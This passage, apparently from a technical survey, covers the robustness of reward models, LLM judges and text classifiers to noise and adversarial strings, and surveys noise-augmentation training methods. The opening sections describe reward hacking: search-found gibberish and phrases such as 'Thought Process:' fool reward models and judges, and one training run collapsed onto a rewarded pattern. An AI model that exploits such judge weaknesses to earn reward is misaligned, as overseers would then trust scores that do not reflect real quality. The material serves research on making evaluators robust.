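A second version of the search did even better against the Llama-based model, averaging +43.78 and outscoring GPT-5's answer in all 800 comparisons.

The Llama-based model would have easily passed a test that used only the random strings. Passing such a test therefore does not show that a model is robust to strings found by search, because a tester can draw only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. When 800 random strings all fail, the true success rate for random strings is plausibly below about 0.4%. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{10{,}240}$ strings of this length. Even if only one string in a trillion beat a good answer, $10^{10{,}228}$ strings would do so, and a search needs to find only one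 of them.

Random strings did not score highly, so the model does not give high scores to everything unlike its training data. The high scores depend on particular patterns of tokens.

The random test may be adequate for a model that only grades finished work from people who are not trying to cheat, but not for a reward model used in training, because training is itself a search for answers that score well. In the collapsed run that Zhao, Liu and colleagues described, ordinary training arrived at "Thought Process:" because the judge rewarded it, even though nobody had designed an attack.

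Yes-or-no judges show a similar gap. *Checking the Checkers* reports that short strings found by search raised false positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The review treats these rates as an upper bound. With more realistic additions, the rates were 27.5% to 58% for Llama-based judges and at most 23% for Qwen- and Gemma-based judges.

The review also cites evidence that simple patterns fool judges that write out a verdict in up to 77.9% of cases, while models trained to output a score directly stay robust. The Skywork models output scores directly, yet gibberish found by search fooled them almost every time. Such models may well be safer against simple patterns like a stray colon, but that is little evidence of how they handle strings optimised against them.

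### Reward models under harmless changes

Testers can also check a reward model by adding noise to answers. If they make the same harmless change to both answers in a pair, the better one should still score higher. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 changes to the pairs in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Some came from earlier tests of classifiers, including the random user names and web addresses used by Ribeiro and colleagues and the phrase "and true is true", repeated five times, from Naik and colleagues. Others included typing errors, paraphrases and extra quotation marks.

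Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer scores higher, so guessing would give 50%. All ten reward models tested lost accuracy when the pairs were changed, and some changes pushed models below 50%. Seven of the ten models score answers directly. The most accurate of these on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

The benchmark's mathematical pairs contained a spurious cue. The correct solution always gave the final answer in a box, and the wrong one always gave it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a model's accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%, evidently because part of its original score depended on the box.

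To make a reward model more stable, they trained it to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. If $s$ is the human score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\tilde{y}$ is a paraphrase of $y$ that a language model wrote, training minimises the average of

$$(r(x,y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y}))^2$$

with $\alpha = 10$ in most experiments. They compared this with ordinary label-preserving training, which treats the paraphrase as one more example:

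$$(r(x,y) - s)^2 + (r(x,\tilde{y}) - s)^2$$

Suppose a human scores an answer 4, and the model scores it 3.5 and its paraphrase 4.5. The loss is 0.5 under label-preserving training, because both scores are close to 4, but 0.25 + 10 = 10.25 under consistency training, because the two scores differ. If the model instead scores both texts 3, the loss is 2 under label-preserving training and 1 under consistency training. Consistency training therefore puts much more weight on stability than on accuracy.

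The table shows ranking accuracy on the original pairs and, after the arrow, on the altered ones.

| Type of prompt | Normal training | Paraphrases as extra examples | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

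Consistency training roughly halved the drop on both kinds of chat. It also helped with changes other than paraphrases, reducing the average drop from those changes on chat from 15.9 to 8.3 points. Jia and Liang's retrained model recovered much less when the distractors changed, perhaps because paraphrases vary more than sentences produced by a single method.

However, accuracy on the original pairs fell in every row, by 1.7 to 5.7 points, which also makes the drop from original to altered pairs smaller. On chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, 3.1 from lower accuracy on the original pairs and 4.3 from higher accuracy on the altered ones. On safety, the drop shrank only because accuracy on the original pairs fell, and accuracy on the altered pairs was 2.2 points lower than after normal training.

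Wu and colleagues argue that the altered pairs are the better guide to quality, because models may have overfitted the original benchmark. The swapped box and heading support this argument. But some of the drop in accuracy on the original pairs may be a real loss of quality, and the table doesn't distinguish that from reduced overfitting. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the altered pairs to compare other training methods.

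They also tested the reward models in use. A language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the one with the highest score. In this and a related test, answers chosen with the help of the consistency-trained model beat those from the normally trained one in up to 59% of comparisons. LLaMA3-70B, which had accepted four-fifths of the empty answers in Zhao, Liu and colleagues' tests, judged these comparisons. It grades real answers like these much better, but human verdicts on a sample of the comparisons would make the result more convincing.

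## How noisy training data are built: random symbols in a detector of AI-written text

A detector of AI-written text is a classifier with two labels, "human" and "AI". In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) trained detectors for Czech to check an earlier finding that detectors wrongly flag essays by non-native speakers of English. An invisible character made one of their detectors appear to have this bias. They then added random symbols to the training texts to make the detector less sensitive to rare characters.

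The detector used RobeCzech, a Czech version of RoBERTa. About half of its 4,766 training texts were written by humans, mostly from newspapers and magazines, and the rest were continuations by GPT-4o. The detector correctly classified 71.6% of essays by Czech schoolchildren as human, compared with 52.4% of essays by non-native speakers. But the children's essays contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces but prevent a line break. When Al Ali and colleagues replaced them with ordinary spaces, the detector classified only 42.4% of the children's essays as human.

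None of the training texts contained a non-breaking space, so the detector cannot have learned to link that character to human authors. Al Ali and colleagues suspect that it instead learned to treat any rare token as evidence of a human author. That is plausible, because the human training texts were much harder for a language model to predict than GPT-4o's. If this explanation is right, adding random symbols to both the human and the GPT-4o training texts should weaken that association.

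### The recipe

For a text of $w$ words, the program works as follows:

1. It makes the punctuation uniform.
2. It draws a number $x$ from a normal distribution with mean $0.02w$ and standard deviation $0.004w$. It then rounds $x$ to get the number of noise words, treating negative results as zero.
3. It draws a length for each noise word from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, rounds it in the same way, and fills the word with random printable characters from Unicode, the standard that covers nearly all writing systems.
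4. It inserts the noise words at random positions.
5. It joins all the words, using an ordinary space 97% of the time. Otherwise it uses line breaks, tabs or non-breaking spaces, nearly always one at a time.

A 200-word text gets four noise words on average, and between three and five about 94% of the time. About 31% of these words have no characters and leave only an extra space, 38% have one character, 24% have two and 7% have three or more. So the text gains only about four random characters, and about six of the gaps between its words change. A sentence might become "The committee met ᚠ on Tuesday to discuss Ⴟ≉ the budget."

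The rounding in the second step makes the recipe unsuitable for short texts. The expected number of noise words in a 20-word message is 0.4, which usually rounds to zero, and only about 7% of such messages would receive any random character. This hardly mattered for Al Ali and colleagues, whose training texts averaged over 500 tokens. A developer using the recipe on text messages could decide separately at each gap whether to insert a noise word.

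### What the noise changed

The table compares detectors trained without and with noise. For the second detector, Al Ali and colleagues also added noise to the test texts. Some collections contained only human or only AI texts, so one of the error rates is missing for them.

| Test texts | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the training texts | 0.3% → 0.9% | 1.0% → 1.0% |
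| Online news | 27.8% → 14.0% | 0.3% → 0.6% |
| Wikipedia | 15.2% → 10.7% | 11.4% → 15.9% |
| Texts by another model, Llama 3.1 | – | 7.3% → 12.6% |
| Essays by non-native speakers | 47.6% → 32.6% | – |
| Essays by schoolchildren | 28.4% → 37.7% | – |
| Thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT | 66.2% → 35.0% | – |

Accuracy on familiar texts without added noise fell only slightly, from 99.3% to 99.0%, a difference of about two texts out of 598. The clearest improvement was on online news, where false alarms halved and the detector missed almost no more AI texts than before.

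On Wikipedia, the detector mislabeled fewer human articles as AI-written but missed more AI ones, so its accuracy stayed at 86.7%. It labeled text human more often but was no better at telling the two apart. The same shift could explain some of the large improvement on the thesis abstracts, since they were all human-written and a detector that labeled everything human would make no errors on them.

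The original detector did better on the schoolchildren's essays, but it benefited from their non-breaking spaces. With the spaces replaced, it recognised only 42.4% of these essays, while the noise-trained detector recognised 62.3% of the unmodified ones. Al Ali and colleagues don't report testing the noise-trained detector with the spaces replaced, which would have been the most direct test of whether it still relied on them.

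The two detectors also differed in the final stage of training, which took three passes through the data for the detector trained without noise and only one for the detector trained with it. Each detector was trained only once. The noise probably helped on some unfamiliar texts, but the experiment cannot show how much of the change was due to the noise.

Replacing all unusual spaces before classification would remove this cue more simply. Al Ali and colleagues did that for a commercial detector, which wrongly flagged only 1% of the schoolchildren's essays and 4% of the older abstracts. However, cleaning removes only cues that developers already know about, while training on random symbols might also reduce reliance on rare characters that nobody has noticed.

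### Deleting, swapping and punctuating

Most earlier recipes had a different purpose, data augmentation, which means creating extra training examples by altering existing ones. Developers hoped this would improve accuracy on clean text when labelled texts were scarce.

Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, make each new copy of a sentence with one of four operations:

- replace $n$ words with synonyms
- insert synonyms of $n$ words from the sentence at random positions
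- swap two random words, $n$ times
- delete each word with probability $\alpha$

For a sentence of $l$ words, the number of changes is $n = \alpha l$. With the usual setting of $\alpha = 0.1$, a 200-word text would have 20 words replaced, 20 inserted, 20 pairs swapped or about 20 deleted. This alters the text much more than four short strings of symbols would, and it can change the meaning. Deleting "not" from "not funny" reverses the sentiment, but the altered copy keeps the original label.

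*AEDA* (Karimi, Rossi and Prati, 2021) avoids that problem by only adding punctuation. The method inserts a random number of marks, from 1 to a third of the sentence's word count, at random positions. Each mark is a full stop, comma, colon, semicolon, question mark or exclamation mark. A 200-word text could gain up to 66 marks, but all its words would stay in order.

Both groups tested sentence classification on five datasets, using two kinds of network that had not been pretrained as language models. The table gives the average change in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

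| Training sentences | EDA, tested by Wei and Zou | EDA, tested by Karimi and colleagues | AEDA, tested by Karimi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | +3.0 | +1.8 | +3.2 |
| 2,000 | +0.8 | −1.4 | +1.0 |
| 5,000 | +0.9 | −1.6 | +0.4 |
| All available | +0.8 | −1.6 | +0.5 |

Karimi and colleagues blame EDA's losses on deletion and substitution, which can remove information. Their use of 16 copies per sentence at every dataset size probably also hurt EDA, since Wei and Zou recommended four for larger datasets and found no benefit from more. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to EDA. Karimi and colleagues also had to make their own split between training and test data.

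The gains were smaller for a pretrained network. Adding one punctuated copy of each sentence raised BERT's accuracy from 91.10% to 91.76% on film reviews and from 97.0% to 97.2% on a question-sorting task with 500 test items, where 0.2 points is one more correct answer. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter, 2021) cites evidence that many augmentation methods do not improve large pretrained models, which already tolerate many of the changes these methods make.

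These experiments also measured accuracy only on ordinary sentences. A model can gain a point of accuracy on such sentences without becoming any less likely to change its prediction when a noise string is added.

### Blanking words and misspelling them

In *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) developed noise for networks that predict words. One version replaces some words with an underscore, and another replaces them with random words, drawing common words more often than rare ones. The underscore is a cleaner alteration because it removes a word without shortening the text, as deletion would, or introducing a new meaning, as a replacement word would.

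Xie and colleagues linked this noise to smoothing, an older technique for estimating the probability of rare word sequences. If "purple bicycle" never appears in the training data, its probability can be estimated partly from how common "bicycle" is in general. Randomly changing the preceding word has a similar effect, because it trains the network not to rely completely on that word. *Induced Model Matching* (2024) argues that the link holds only in select cases when the noise changes just the context and not the word to be predicted. Xie and colleagues reported gains in language modelling and machine translation, so their results are indirect evidence about classifiers.

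Character noise changes the spelling of words. The survey by Bayer and colleagues describes several operations Belinkov and Bisk used on translation data, including swapping two letters ("cehese" for "cheese"), scrambling the whole word ("eseehc") and replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard ("cheeae").

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on noisy news stories. Its accuracy at sorting stories by topic rose by 13% at a noise rate of 0.3, while its accuracy on clean stories went from 67% to 68%. A larger Qwen model gained 19% on film reviews at the same noise rate, with no loss on clean ones. These gains are much bigger than those from EDA, but they were measured on noisy test texts, where an untrained model has more errors to correct.

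### Penalising different predictions

Developers can also train classifiers for consistency, as Wu and colleagues did with reward models. The loss then penalises different predictions for a clean text and its noisy copy. With $n$ labelled texts $x_i$, $m$ further texts $u_j$ and their noisy copies $\tilde{u}_j$, a common form is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{y_i}(x_i) + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_k p_k(u_j)\log\frac{p_k(u_j)}{p_k(\tilde{u}_j)}$$

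The first term is the ordinary training loss on the correct labels $y_i$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Suppose a spam filter gives an original message a 90% probability of being spam. The penalty before weighting is 0.23 if its noisy copy gets 60%, 0.01 if the copy gets 85%, and zero if it gets 90%.

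The second term doesn't use labels, so developers can apply it to unlabelled texts. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (2019) proposes this because labelled collections are often small and unlabelled text is plentiful. The first term is still necessary, because a model could minimize the second by giving every text the same probabilities, which would make it useless as a classifier. If the model's prediction for the clean text is wrong, the penalty may also train it to make the same mistake on the noisy version.

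*An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) explains why realistic changes can work better here than simple random noise. One such change is back-translation, in which a program translates a text into another language and back. The result usually keeps the meaning, so the classifier can safely be trained to give it the same prediction as the original, and it varies more than a text with a few random edits. Attaching symbols to an intact text also keeps the meaning, but deleting half of its words may not.

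### How much noise, and where

Wei and Zou found that changing about 10% of the words in a sentence worked well for all four of their operations. At higher rates, random deletion severely reduced accuracy, while random insertion was still fairly safe because it kept the original words in order. For training sets of only 500 sentences, they recommended making 16 copies of each sentence with 5% of the words changed.

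Developers can add noisy copies to the clean texts or replace the clean texts with them. Adding copies keeps the original examples but makes training longer. If every training text contains noise, a clean text becomes unfamiliar, so it is safer to leave some untouched. (Al Ali and colleagues avoided the mismatch by adding noise at test time too.)

Random positions matter because a network can otherwise learn where the noise goes, as Jia and Liang's reading system probably did when it learned to ignore the last sentence. The length of the noise should vary for a similar reason. The Unicode recipe rarely produces a noise word longer than three characters, so its training data contain few strings like the 40-character one a spammer might append.

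Generating new noise on each pass through the training data also helps. EDA and AEDA make a fixed number of altered copies of each sentence, so over ten passes the network receives each copy ten times with the same label and may start to memorise it. With fresh noise, the same string of several random symbols will rarely recur, so there is little to memorise.

### The same noise for every label

If developers add noise to texts of only one label, the noise becomes a spurious cue, like the planted dates and names. This can easily happen by accident because developers often use augmentation to enlarge a small class.

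Suppose a training set contains 900 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages. To balance it, a developer makes eight copies of each spam message and adds random symbols to every copy. There are now 900 spam messages, of which 800 contain random symbols. If just one legitimate message contains such symbols, their weight in a naive Bayes filter that records only whether they are present is

$$\ln\frac{800/900}{1/900} = \ln 800 \approx 6.7$$

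A legitimate message with a 1% probability of being spam has log-odds of −4.6. Adding a random symbol would raise them to +2.1, or a spam probability of 89%. The developer wanted the filter to ignore random symbols but instead made them very strong evidence of spam.

As with padded spam, the remedy is to add noise to the same share of texts in each class. The amount of noise per text should also match, since a filter could otherwise learn that two symbols mean "legitimate" and ten mean "spam". The Unicode recipe matches the amounts for texts of equal length, because its settings depend only on the number of words.

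Balanced noise also weakens any real evidence rare characters provide about whether a text is AI-written. This loss may be worthwhile in a detector, because anyone can paste a rare character into an AI-written text.

### What the tokenizer does to noise

A misspelled word may split into more tokens than the correct spelling, so a small edit can affect a model a lot. Tao and colleagues counted how many tokens changed after single edits, using five families of tokenizers at a 10% noise rate. Changing one character affected 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word affected only 1.0 to 1.7.

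They also compared networks that represent each sentence as a list of numbers, and scored how well the lists reflected how similar pairs of sentences were. With 10% of characters changed, a network that reads characters one at a time kept 70% of its score on clean text, while three networks that use word fragments kept between 49% and 55%. All four held up about equally well when words were missing, which fits the explanation that broken tokens cause much of the damage from misspelling. The number of changed tokens doesn't fully explain the effect of an edit, though, because word edits moved the representation about three times as far as character edits that changed equally many tokens.

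Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted an invisible control character after every character of the GSM8K arithmetic problems. This turns "the" into six tokens, three of them noise. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasoned before answering still solved 57.5% of the problems, down from 95.6%. Most of the larger models tested lost only a few points when the researchers split clean problems into single characters, so the splitting alone does not explain the drop.

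Inserting one capital "A" after every character reduced the Qwen model's accuracy to 3.2%, but inserting two did less harm. The tokenizer had often merged the single "A" with a neighbouring letter, so real text and noise ended up in the same token. When Zhuo and colleagues forced every character into a separate token, the difference between inserting one "A" and two disappeared.

These tests involved arithmetic, not classification, but they suggest where to place training noise. The Unicode recipe puts its random strings between words, which leaves most of the original tokens intact. Random characters inside words would damage the text, and enough of them could make it an invalid input. Developers should therefore check how the tokenizer splits a sample.

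The variety of symbols matters too. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, accuracy was 67.1% when the noise repeated one control character and 2.2% when it used all 256. A model trained on a single symbol might learn little more than to skip that symbol. Even varied noise may become uniform before it reaches the network, because some tokenizers replace every character missing from their vocabulary with the same "unknown" token.

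### Protection against other kinds of noise

Random noise protects best against noise that resembles it. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) studied the replacement of letters with lookalikes, as in "!d10t", which people use to get insults past moderation software. When their program replaced 10% of characters this way, a classifier gave 24.1% of toxic comments a lower toxicity score. People could still read such text easily, and recovered at least 93% of the characters even when 80% had been replaced.

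For training, Eger and colleagues replaced each character with a lookalike with probability 0.2. Higher rates did not seem to help. They drew the training and test lookalikes from different lists with only modest overlap, so memorising replacements would not have been enough. This training made models more robust on most tasks. Replacing letters with random characters also helped in general, but less than using lookalikes, so only part of the benefit was specific to lookalikes.

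Tao and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained a sentence network on noisy copies. Without this training, the network kept 52% of its clean score at 10% character noise. Training with altered characters raised that share to 59% but slightly lowered the clean score, and it helped only with character noise. Training with a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise protected equally well against altered characters and kept the network robust to missing words.

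A developer who knows what kind of noise to expect should train on that kind. Otherwise, a mixture is reasonable. Neither experiment tested strings that an attacker finds by search.

### Higher confidence in wrong answers

Training on altered copies can raise a classifier's accuracy but make its confidence less trustworthy. Rayz and Bihani (2023), in *Text Data Augmentation*, found that confidence in all decisions, right or wrong, increased as they applied more augmentation. Their poster abstract gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

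Suppose a classifier is 88% accurate with an average confidence of 90%, and augmentation raises these to 89% and 96%. It now makes slightly fewer mistakes, but its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 7 points instead of 2. A moderation system that sends only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer would then send the reviewer fewer of the classifier's mistakes.

A likely cause is that training on extra copies pushes the probability of each text's label further towards 100%. Temperature scaling could correct the average confidence afterwards, but developers would need to choose its constant using texts outside the training data and then check noisy texts separately.

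### Random tokens in pre-training data

Noise can also enter a classifier earlier, through the web pages used to pretrain language models. Some pages contain gibberish because of decoding errors or poor maintenance. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, tested the effect by training versions of GPT-2 on web text in which 1%, 5% or 20% of the data was random tokens. This noise has no labels, so training on it is neither label-preserving nor rejection training.

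Even at 20%, the noise raised the loss on clean text by only about 1%. Ru and colleagues then kept each network fixed and trained two types of classifier on its output, a linear one and a small neural network. They used four tasks, three about sentiment and one about the topic of newsgroup posts.

| Noise in pre-training | Average accuracy, linear classifier | Average accuracy, small neural network |
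|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16% | 71.02% |
| 1% random tokens | 71.28% | 71.55% |
| 5% random tokens | 71.13% | 70.93% |
| 20% random tokens | 71.26% | 71.26% |
| 5% tokens from a narrow range | 69.78% | 71.08% |

Tokens drawn from nearly the whole vocabulary made almost no difference to the linear classifier's accuracy, while tokens from a narrow range reduced it by 1.4 points. Most of this narrower noise came from about 2,000 neighbouring entries in a vocabulary of roughly 50,000, which gave the network a pattern to learn. Yet the network trained on it had a lower language-modelling loss on clean text than the one trained on 5% of the broader noise, so a lower loss did not guarantee better classification.

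The loss disappeared with the small neural network, which suggests that the useful information was still present but harder for a linear classifier to extract. Ru and colleagues also tried adding slight noise to the pretrained network's output and training the linear classifier so that its gradients, the directions in which training would adjust it, stay similar with and without the noise. This raised accuracy from 69.78% to 70.67%, but it also raised the accuracy of the network pretrained without noise from 71.16% to 71.85%, so it seems to be more a general improvement in training than a repair for noisy data.

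## Why it matters which words the training noise hits

The Unicode recipe inserts symbols between words without changing the words. Recipes that delete or replace words damage the text, so it matters which words they hit. In a film review, noise on words like "romance" makes genre a less useful cue for sentiment. Noise on words like "excellent" forces the classifier to rely more on other cues that go with the label, including genre.

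In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) worked out this effect for a linear model and then tested it on real classifiers.

### A model with two features

Suppose $x_1$ measures how favourable a review's opinion words are, and $x_2$ measures how much the film sounds like a romance rather than a horror film. The rating $y$ depends only on the opinion words, so $y = x_1 + u$, where $u$ is unrelated random variation. Both features have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because romances happen to get better reviews in this collection.

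Linear regression chooses the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that minimise the average squared error of the prediction $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. With $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ for the variances of the features and $\sigma_{12}$, $\sigma_{1y}$ and $\sigma_{2y}$ for the covariances, the solution is

$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2\,\sigma_{1y} - \sigma_{12}\,\sigma_{2y}}{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_{12}^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2\,\sigma_{2y} - \sigma_{12}\,\sigma_{1y}}{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_{12}^2}$$

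Here $\sigma_{1y} = 1$ and $\sigma_{2y} = \sigma_{12} = 0.8$. Adding independent noise to a feature raises its variance but does not change the covariances. For example, noise of variance 0.5 on $x_1$ gives $w_1 = (1 - 0.64)/(1.5 - 0.64) = 0.42$.

| Noise in the training data | Weight on opinion words | Weight on genre |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Variance 0.5 on opinion words | 0.42 | 0.47 |
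| Variance 0.5 on opinion words and 1 on genre | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Variance 1 on genre only | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On clean data, the regression gives genre no weight, because genre adds nothing once the opinion words are known exactly. Noise on the opinion words makes them a less accurate measure of opinion. Genre then supplies some of the missing information and gets slightly more weight than the opinion words. Adding noise to genre as well makes it a worse substitute, so most of the weight returns to the opinion words, even though they are still noisy. Noise on genre alone changes nothing, because genre already had no weight.

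If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the noise variances on opinion words and genre, the ratio of the weights is

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = \frac{0.8\,n_1}{0.36 + n_2}$$

The extra noise on genre makes predictions worse where the old correlation still holds. Suppose the measure of opinion is blurred in both training and use, and developers add noise to genre only in training. The average squared error (leaving out $u$) then rises from 0.21 to 0.26 on reviews like the training reviews, but falls from 0.64 to 0.37 on reviews where genre and opinion are unrelated.

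Kaushik and colleagues argue that although the words of a real review aren't blurred, a network trained on limited data learns an imperfect representation of them, which has a similar effect. They also consider a model in which the reviewer's opinion causes the words, rather than the reverse. The words then reveal the opinion only imperfectly, so the regression gives genre some weight even on clean data, and adding noise to genre alone is enough to reduce that weight.

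### Corrupting film reviews

To test the prediction, Kaushik and colleagues needed to know which words in a text justify its label. They used 1,700 film reviews from an earlier project in which people had edited each review until the opposite label applied, changing only what they had to, so a review of a horror film was still about a horror film. The words the editors changed are the marked words here, and the rest are unmarked.

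In the training reviews, a program replaced between 10% and 100% of the marked words with random words from the vocabulary and kept the original labels. In separate runs, it did the same to the unmarked words. The results are averages over five repeats of each run. The test texts had no noise and included ordinary film reviews, the edited versions of film reviews, and three collections from outside film: Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. These three collections had equal numbers of positive and negative texts, so guessing would score 50%.

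The table gives accuracy in percent for a support vector machine (SVM) that ignores word order, and for BERT.

| Classifier and test texts | No noise | Half of marked words | All marked words | Half of unmarked words | All unmarked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, film reviews | 87.8 | 84.5 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 78.0 |
| SVM, edited film reviews | 51.8 | 33.5 | 17.1 | 63.7 | 74.3 |
| SVM, Amazon | 73.2 | 63.7 | 46.5 | 76.6 | 76.9 |
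| SVM, tweets | 62.5 | 58.3 | 50.1 | 65.6 | 66.4 |
| SVM, Yelp | 79.9 | 71.4 | 51.5 | 84.1 | 81.4 |
| BERT, film reviews | 87.4 | 84.3 | 69.0 | 85.8 | 71.3 |
| BERT, edited film reviews | 82.2 | 67.5 | 31.8 | 92.8 | 81.0 |
| BERT, Amazon | 76.2 | 73.0 | 56.1 | 71.7 | 61.8 |
| BERT, tweets | 76.4 | 67.4 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 58.7 |
| BERT, Yelp | 83.7 | 80.2 | 52.3 | 78.3 | 70.1 |

The SVM results fit the prediction well. Replacing all the marked words lowered its accuracy on film reviews by 11.1 points, and replacing all the unmarked words lowered it by 9.8. A developer who measured only clean accuracy on film reviews would have thought the two kinds of noise about equally harmful, but on Yelp the same two classifiers scored 51.5% and 81.4%.

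With every marked word replaced in training, the SVM still learned enough from the remaining words to classify 76.7% of film reviews correctly, but this barely helped it classify restaurant and product reviews. On the edited reviews it scored 17.1%, much worse than guessing. An edited review keeps the unmarked words of the original but has the opposite label, so a classifier that depends on those words will usually get it wrong.

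A sentiment classifier that loses the sentiment words unsurprisingly does badly elsewhere, since those words are most of what film and restaurant reviews have in common. The prediction that noise on unmarked words would improve the classifier is harder to satisfy. The SVM did improve on all three outside collections at every noise level, though the gains were modest. The largest gain on Yelp was 4.2 points, with half of the unmarked words replaced. Because unmarked words greatly outnumber marked ones, the SVM improved despite losing much more of its training text than it did when the noise hit the marked words.

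BERT fits this pattern less well. Noise on up to 30% of the unmarked words raised its accuracy on Amazon and Yelp by 1 to 3 points but slightly lowered it on tweets. With more noise, it got worse on all three. BERT may have had less to gain because it relied less on spurious cues to begin with, and the random words may also have destroyed the context it uses to interpret the remaining ones.

BERT's jump on the edited reviews, from 82.2% to about 93%, is also weaker evidence than it looks. It appeared with only 10% noise, and 10% noise on words chosen in other ways (described below) produced almost the same jump. Perhaps the run without noise was a poor one.

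### Highlighted words and sentence pairs

The pattern was weaker on another set of film reviews, in which people had highlighted evidence for the label without editing anything. The SVM scored 68.8% on Yelp when half of the highlighted words were replaced and 77.4% when half of the other words were. Replacing all of the highlighted words lowered the score to 59.3%, and replacing all of the others lowered it to 61.6%, both far below the 76.2% it reached without noise. Readers may have left some evidence unmarked, in which case noise on the other words also destroys relevant ones.

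Longformer, a relative of BERT for long texts, dropped from 88.6% to 62.2% on Yelp when all the highlighted words were replaced, and to 84.7% when all the others were. Kaushik and colleagues describe the second change as a gain of 3.9 points in their text, but their table shows a loss of that size. (At 50% noise there was a real gain, of 1.3 points.)

They also tested BERT on SNLI pairs with at least ten marked words. No neutral pairs had that many, so BERT only had to choose between entailment and contradiction. Replacing all the marked words in training lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 71.9% on similar pairs and from 75.6% to 53.3% on MultiNLI. Replacing all the unmarked words lowered it to 85.4% and 70.8%. Noise on the unmarked, irrelevant words did less damage, but it did not improve accuracy on the unfamiliar MultiNLI pairs. Many of the selected SNLI pairs had more marked words than unmarked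 ones, which accounts for some of the difference.

Together, these experiments show fairly reliably that adding noise to relevant words makes a classifier worse on unfamiliar text. The benefit of adding noise to irrelevant words is less reliable, and depends on the classifier, the amount of noise, and whether the spurious cue fails in the new setting. For example, Kaushik and colleagues note that a link between genre and sentiment learned from book reviews may not hold for kitchen appliances but could still hold for audiobooks. A classifier that has stopped using the link would gain nothing on audiobook reviews.

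### Attached strings and replaced words

An attached string leaves the opinion words and the genre words intact. In the linear model, it is a third feature unrelated to $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y$. Regression gives that feature a weight of zero and leaves $w_1$ and $w_2$ unchanged. Training on attached strings should therefore teach a classifier to ignore the extra tokens, which is what a developer wants when dealing with hash busters and stray symbols. However, it should not reduce the classifier's tendency to treat "horror" as negative.

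Random replacement hits relevant and irrelevant words at the same rate. If both features get noise of variance $n$, the regression starts to use genre, which it ignored on clean data. The ratio of genre's weight to the relevant feature's weight is $0.8n/(0.36+n)$, which is 0 without noise and 0.47 at $n = 0.5$, and approaches 0.8 as the noise grows.

The result is different for a model that already relies heavily on genre. Suppose the opinion words are blurred by 0.5 from the start, which makes the ratio 1.11. Adding noise of 0.5 to both features then lowers the ratio to 0.93. Uniform noise can therefore raise or lower reliance on a spurious cue, depending on how well the classifier detected the relevant words beforehand.

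This comparison between attached strings and replaced words depends on the linear model, because Kaushik and colleagues only replaced words. Real classifiers will differ from that model somewhat. For example, a classifier that averages its word vectors gives each real word less weight as a text gets longer. It would be easy to repeat their experiment with strings attached to the training reviews, and the linear model predicts little change on the edited reviews.

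### Noise as a penalty on large weights

The weights in the two-feature model follow from an older and more general result. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding a little random noise to a network's inputs has the same effect as training on clean inputs with an extra penalty. (Tikhonov regularization is a family of penalties that favour smooth functions.) If $f(x)$ is the network's output, $E$ is half the average squared error on $n$ clean examples, and the noise on each input has variance $\eta^2$, training on noisy inputs in effect minimises

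$$\tilde{E} = E + \frac{\eta^2}{2n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial f(x_q)}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

The derivatives measure how steeply the output changes with each input. Bishop derived the formula by expanding $f$ around the clean input. Terms proportional to the noise average out to zero because the noise is as often positive as negative. Terms proportional to its square remain, but those involving second derivatives vanish, to this order, at the minimum of the total error.

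In a linear model, the derivative with respect to $x_i$ is the weight $w_i$, so the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\sum_i w_i^2$, which grows as the weights get larger. In the film review example, each feature gets a different amount of noise, so the regression minimises the squared error plus $n_1w_1^2 + n_2w_2^2$.

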